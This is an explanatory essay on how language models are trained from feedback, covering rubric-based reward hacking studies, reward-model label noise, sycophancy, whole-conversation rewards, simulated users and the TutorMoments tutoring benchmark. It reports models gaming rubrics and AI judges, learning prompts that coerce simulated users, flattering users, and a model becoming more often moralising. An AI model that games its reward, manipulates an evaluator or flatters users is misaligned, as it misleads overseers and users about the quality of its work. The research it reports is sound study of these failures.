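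Reward hacking (raising the score without doing the job, as the dust-dumping robot did) has the clearest recent evidence of the problems in the 2023 survey. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and science questions. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

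A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues can't show that this imbalance caused the decline, and their final verdicts come from AI judges. Still, one would expect this result when a reward leaves out features that people care about.

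One partial remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes the policy's target less predictable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues more optimistically that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both findings could be right, because scattered errors may largely cancel out, while the policy can exploit a consistent preference for longer answers.

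Reward models also remain hard to check. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a set of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to detect. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin by which a small model separated good answers from bad, and flipping 33% did the same for a larger model.

Flattery seems to be a more manageable problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging or moralising. But AI judges can bring the problem back, because any bias they have toward long or flattering answers directly affects the reward.

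None of the new methods removes disagreement between people. Checkable rewards avoid it because they are used only for tasks with right answers, and with rubrics, whoever writes the criteria makes the decision. It is often hard to tell how much people disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which didn't report how often their raters agreed.

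## From Anthropic to humans&amp;, 2024 to 2026

At Anthropic, Peng went from robots and mushroom-picking tasks to models that millions of people use. Besides post-training, she worked on national security evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. She was also on a team that tried to keep the company's technology from lying or damaging its users' mental health, according to the opening of Metz's New York Times article, reprinted in Telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*.

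Little of this work appeared under her name, so outsiders can't tell which methods were hers or whether she ever tried anything like her feature questions on Claude.

### What Peng said in January 2026

Peng publicly criticised Anthropic in January 2026, when humans& announced its funding. *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, a sardonic commentary on the company, quotes her remarks to the New York Times. She said Anthropic was training its model to work autonomously and "loved to highlight" how its models had "churned for eight hours, 24 hours, 50 hours" on a task. "That was never my motivation," she said. "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

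Metz's paraphrase goes further than Peng's quoted words, which are about autonomy. He writes that she came to realise that Anthropic, like many other AI companies, was trying to build technology that would systematically replace people in the workforce. Autonomy doesn't necessarily mean replacement, because a model that works alone for 50 hours may be doing a job that nobody would otherwise have done.

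She made a different claim to TechCrunch. It felt to her as though the "first paradigm of scaling" was ending, in which developers trained question-answering models to be "very smart at particular verticals" (specialised fields). In the next phase, the average user would be "trying to figure out what to do with all these things". This forecast about how people will adopt AI could be right even if pairwise comparisons recorded people's wishes perfectly. She does not mention RLHF in any of these quotations.

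Her earlier research gives some support to her view of autonomy. A model trained on limited feedback has to guess what its user wants, and a long task involves many guesses. Suppose an agent makes 50 independent choices that depend on the user's taste and gets each one right 98% of the time. The probability that it gets all of them right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Having the user available for at least some of those choices would help. In Peng's 2024 robot study, asking people about their personal preferences worked better than letting a language model guess.

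But this is an argument for asking the user questions, and richer feedback would make autonomous agents better too. Asking may take ten minutes, and an agent that asked good questions at the start could then work alone for 50 hours. Peng's own robots also had to work without supervision when they fetched a mug.

The belief that people and machines are complementary doesn't depend on the technical argument either. Even if human feedback could convey exactly what a company wanted, its employees could still object to losing their jobs to a model. In much of programming, software can check the result, so the limits of human feedback matter less, but the worry about replacing people applies just as much. I think the technical argument supports Peng's case best for personal tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning something with other people.

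### Rewarding a whole conversation

Planning with other people is close to what humans& set out to support. Its founders envisioned something like an AI version of a messaging app. Two of its investors, Scale Venture Partners and Felicis, have described how the company intended to train its models. In *Humans&*, Scale Venture Partners contrasts the approach with "single-turn task completion" and says that the models should help users clarify what they intend, propose plans, negotiate trade-offs and keep track of context. Felicis describes it as "expanding the aperture on reinforcement learning", from short-term rewards to how well a group does over time.

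The technical methods are long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Long-horizon training scores a model on how a long series of actions turns out. Multi-agent training puts it in a setting with several participants, who may be people or other models.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a day out for their team and has either a cheap venue or a central one in mind, but doesn't say which. In ordinary RLHF, the model produces two replies, one giving a full plan for the cheap venue and the other asking which kind of venue the user wants. A rater, who usually isn't the user, may well choose the plan because it looks more useful. The reward model then learns to score plans above questions, and the policy learns to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

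If the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the question no longer has to win on its own. The model asks, gets an answer, writes the plan, and receives a score for how well the plan suited the user. Let a right plan be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let p be the probability that the model guesses right, and c the cost of a question in time and patience. Guessing is then worth p on average. Asking is worth 1 − c, so the model should ask when

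c < 1 − p

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. If the model has a 50% chance of guessing right, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5. If it is already 95% sure, guessing is worth 0.95, which is better than asking. Peng's 2024 robot system made a similar decision using a threshold that the researchers set by hand. Training on whole conversations could in principle teach a model when to ask a question.

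Yuchen He, another co-founder, discussed memory with TechCrunch as part of what the company's model would need. A model with memory can reuse a user's answer. If the answer stays true for ten conversations, a penalty of 0.1 for asking the question comes to only 0.01 per conversation, and even the model that is 95% sure should ask it once.

Longer training episodes can also reveal harms that don't show up in ratings of single answers. A reply that comforts an anxious user may look good by itself, but a hundred such replies could leave the user dependent on the chatbot.

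However, the training signal doesn't become richer. A whole project, with perhaps hundreds of messages, gets a single score, and the algorithm has to infer which messages helped. The gain comes when the model is in use and can find out what a particular user wants instead of relying on what raters preferred.

Disagreement also becomes a problem again when there are several users. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two venues. The first is worth 9, 9 and 0 to them, because the third colleague can't get there, and the second is worth 5 to each. The first venue has the higher total, 18 against 15, but the second is much better for the third colleague. Anyone who trains a model on how well a group does has to decide which outcome counts as better in cases like this, and richer feedback from each colleague wouldn't settle it.

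### The case for letting models work alone

Peng seems to have been right that question-answering was giving way to something else, but much of the industry's effort has gone into the autonomy she disliked. For example, VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai built its GLM-5.1 model to work on a single task for up to eight hours, over thousands of tool calls (steps in which a model uses other software). Z.ai then trained GLM-5.2 specifically on long-running tasks such as deep research and complex debugging, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The company attributed GLM-5.3's gains to post-training in more environments and on longer tasks, according to Kylon's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 for coding and cyber defense*.

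These releases show what developers are investing in, but they are only indirect evidence of what users gain. Still, handing over a debugging job has a clear appeal because it saves the user hours, some of which would otherwise go to answering a collaborator's repeated questions. Automated tests can also supply the reward at the end of such a task, without human raters.

Some people who build these agents also dispute that the agents will leave less work for humans. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer that there will be "100 times more engineers than there are today", counting everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. He accepts that companies may hire fewer engineers of the current kind. Cherny has an obvious interest in this forecast, and his broad definition of an engineer makes it more likely to come true. But if he is right, agents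 that work alone for hours would complement people too, and Peng's contrast between autonomy and complementarity would be too sharp.

Collaboration is also harder to score than code. Users may enjoy a conversation because the model flattered them, or resent one in which it usefully disagreed. The benefits may take weeks to appear, and by then it's hard to tell how much the model contributed. People are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations that reinforcement learning needs, so developers often have a language model play the user.

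A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of a prompt that coerces the simulated user into cooperating. With enough training, reinforcement learning will find such a prompt, even if no human would react to it that way. Practising with another model that hasn't learned to act like a person doesn't help much, because the policy only learns to collaborate with models in narrow ways. Simulated users also tend to cooperate more and show less frustration than real ones, which can make an agent look better than it is.

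The simulators are improving. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained OSim, a small open model that imitates users, and it came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any frontier model. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks outside its training, it scored 93.2 for how closely its reactions matched people's, against 93.5 for real users. The team also found that using a language model as the judge in training led to reward hacking, which their detectors could reduce. Better simulators may solve much of the practical problem, but developers would still have to decide what counts as good collaboration.

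### A tutor that holds back

After Peng left in July 2026, humans& released a model called Ampersand and an assistant called Boba. The company reported that Ampersand scored 0.754 on a test called TutorMoments, against 0.500 for its starting model, GLM-5.3. Tutoring is a useful test case because a student may be pleased to get the answer at once but learn little from it.

*TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, tests whether a model helps a student at the right times and otherwise holds back. Ai2 built it from 462 transcripts of real one-to-one maths lessons with American students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the student to do more of the thinking. The test stops a transcript at one of these moments, and a model takes over as tutor for five turns while another language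 model plays the student. In one case, the student is asked what 4/4 means and can only repeat "four fourths", and the model offers the example of a pizza cut into four pieces.

An automated system then scores the model on whether it helped when the teachers thought the student needed it, whether it pushed when the student was ready, and whether it avoided helping too much. Each score is the share of relevant moments that the model handled appropriately.

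When Ai2 told seven models only to use what they knew about good tutoring, they tended to help too much and rarely asked for deeper thinking. Ai2 links this to the models' training, since a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part for the user. The paper, *TutorMoments*, also criticises earlier tests for rewarding behaviours such as withholding the answer without checking whether they suit the moment. This fits Peng's concern about lost information, because a judgment that one answer is more helpful than another doesn't record when a student would be better off without help.

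All seven models did better when a few sentences in the prompt explained the trade-off, so they already had some of the necessary skill and could use it without new training. This matters for Ampersand's result because, if GLM-5.3 had only the plain prompt, better instructions might have closed part of the gap.

Ampersand's score doesn't show that it tutors better than people. The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for appropriate help, 0.182 for appropriate pushing and 0.496 for not helping too much, but the teachers had looked specifically for moments where the tutoring could have gone better. Ai2 also reports the three scores separately, so a single figure of 0.754 doesn't show which kind of decision improved. The scoring is less reliable for pushing than for helping.

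TutorMoments isn't a direct test of Peng's views either. It uses one simulated student, with no group and no memory of earlier lessons, and it measures what the tutor does rather than what anyone learns. To test her argument about feedback, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one on pairwise comparisons and the other on richer feedback, and then compare how the two perform with real users.

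The choice of starting model is more relevant to her objection to autonomy. Z.ai had post-trained GLM-5.3 for coding and long stretches of agent work, but humans& still built a tutor on it. Evidently, a developer can still train a model to work with people after it has been trained to work alone.
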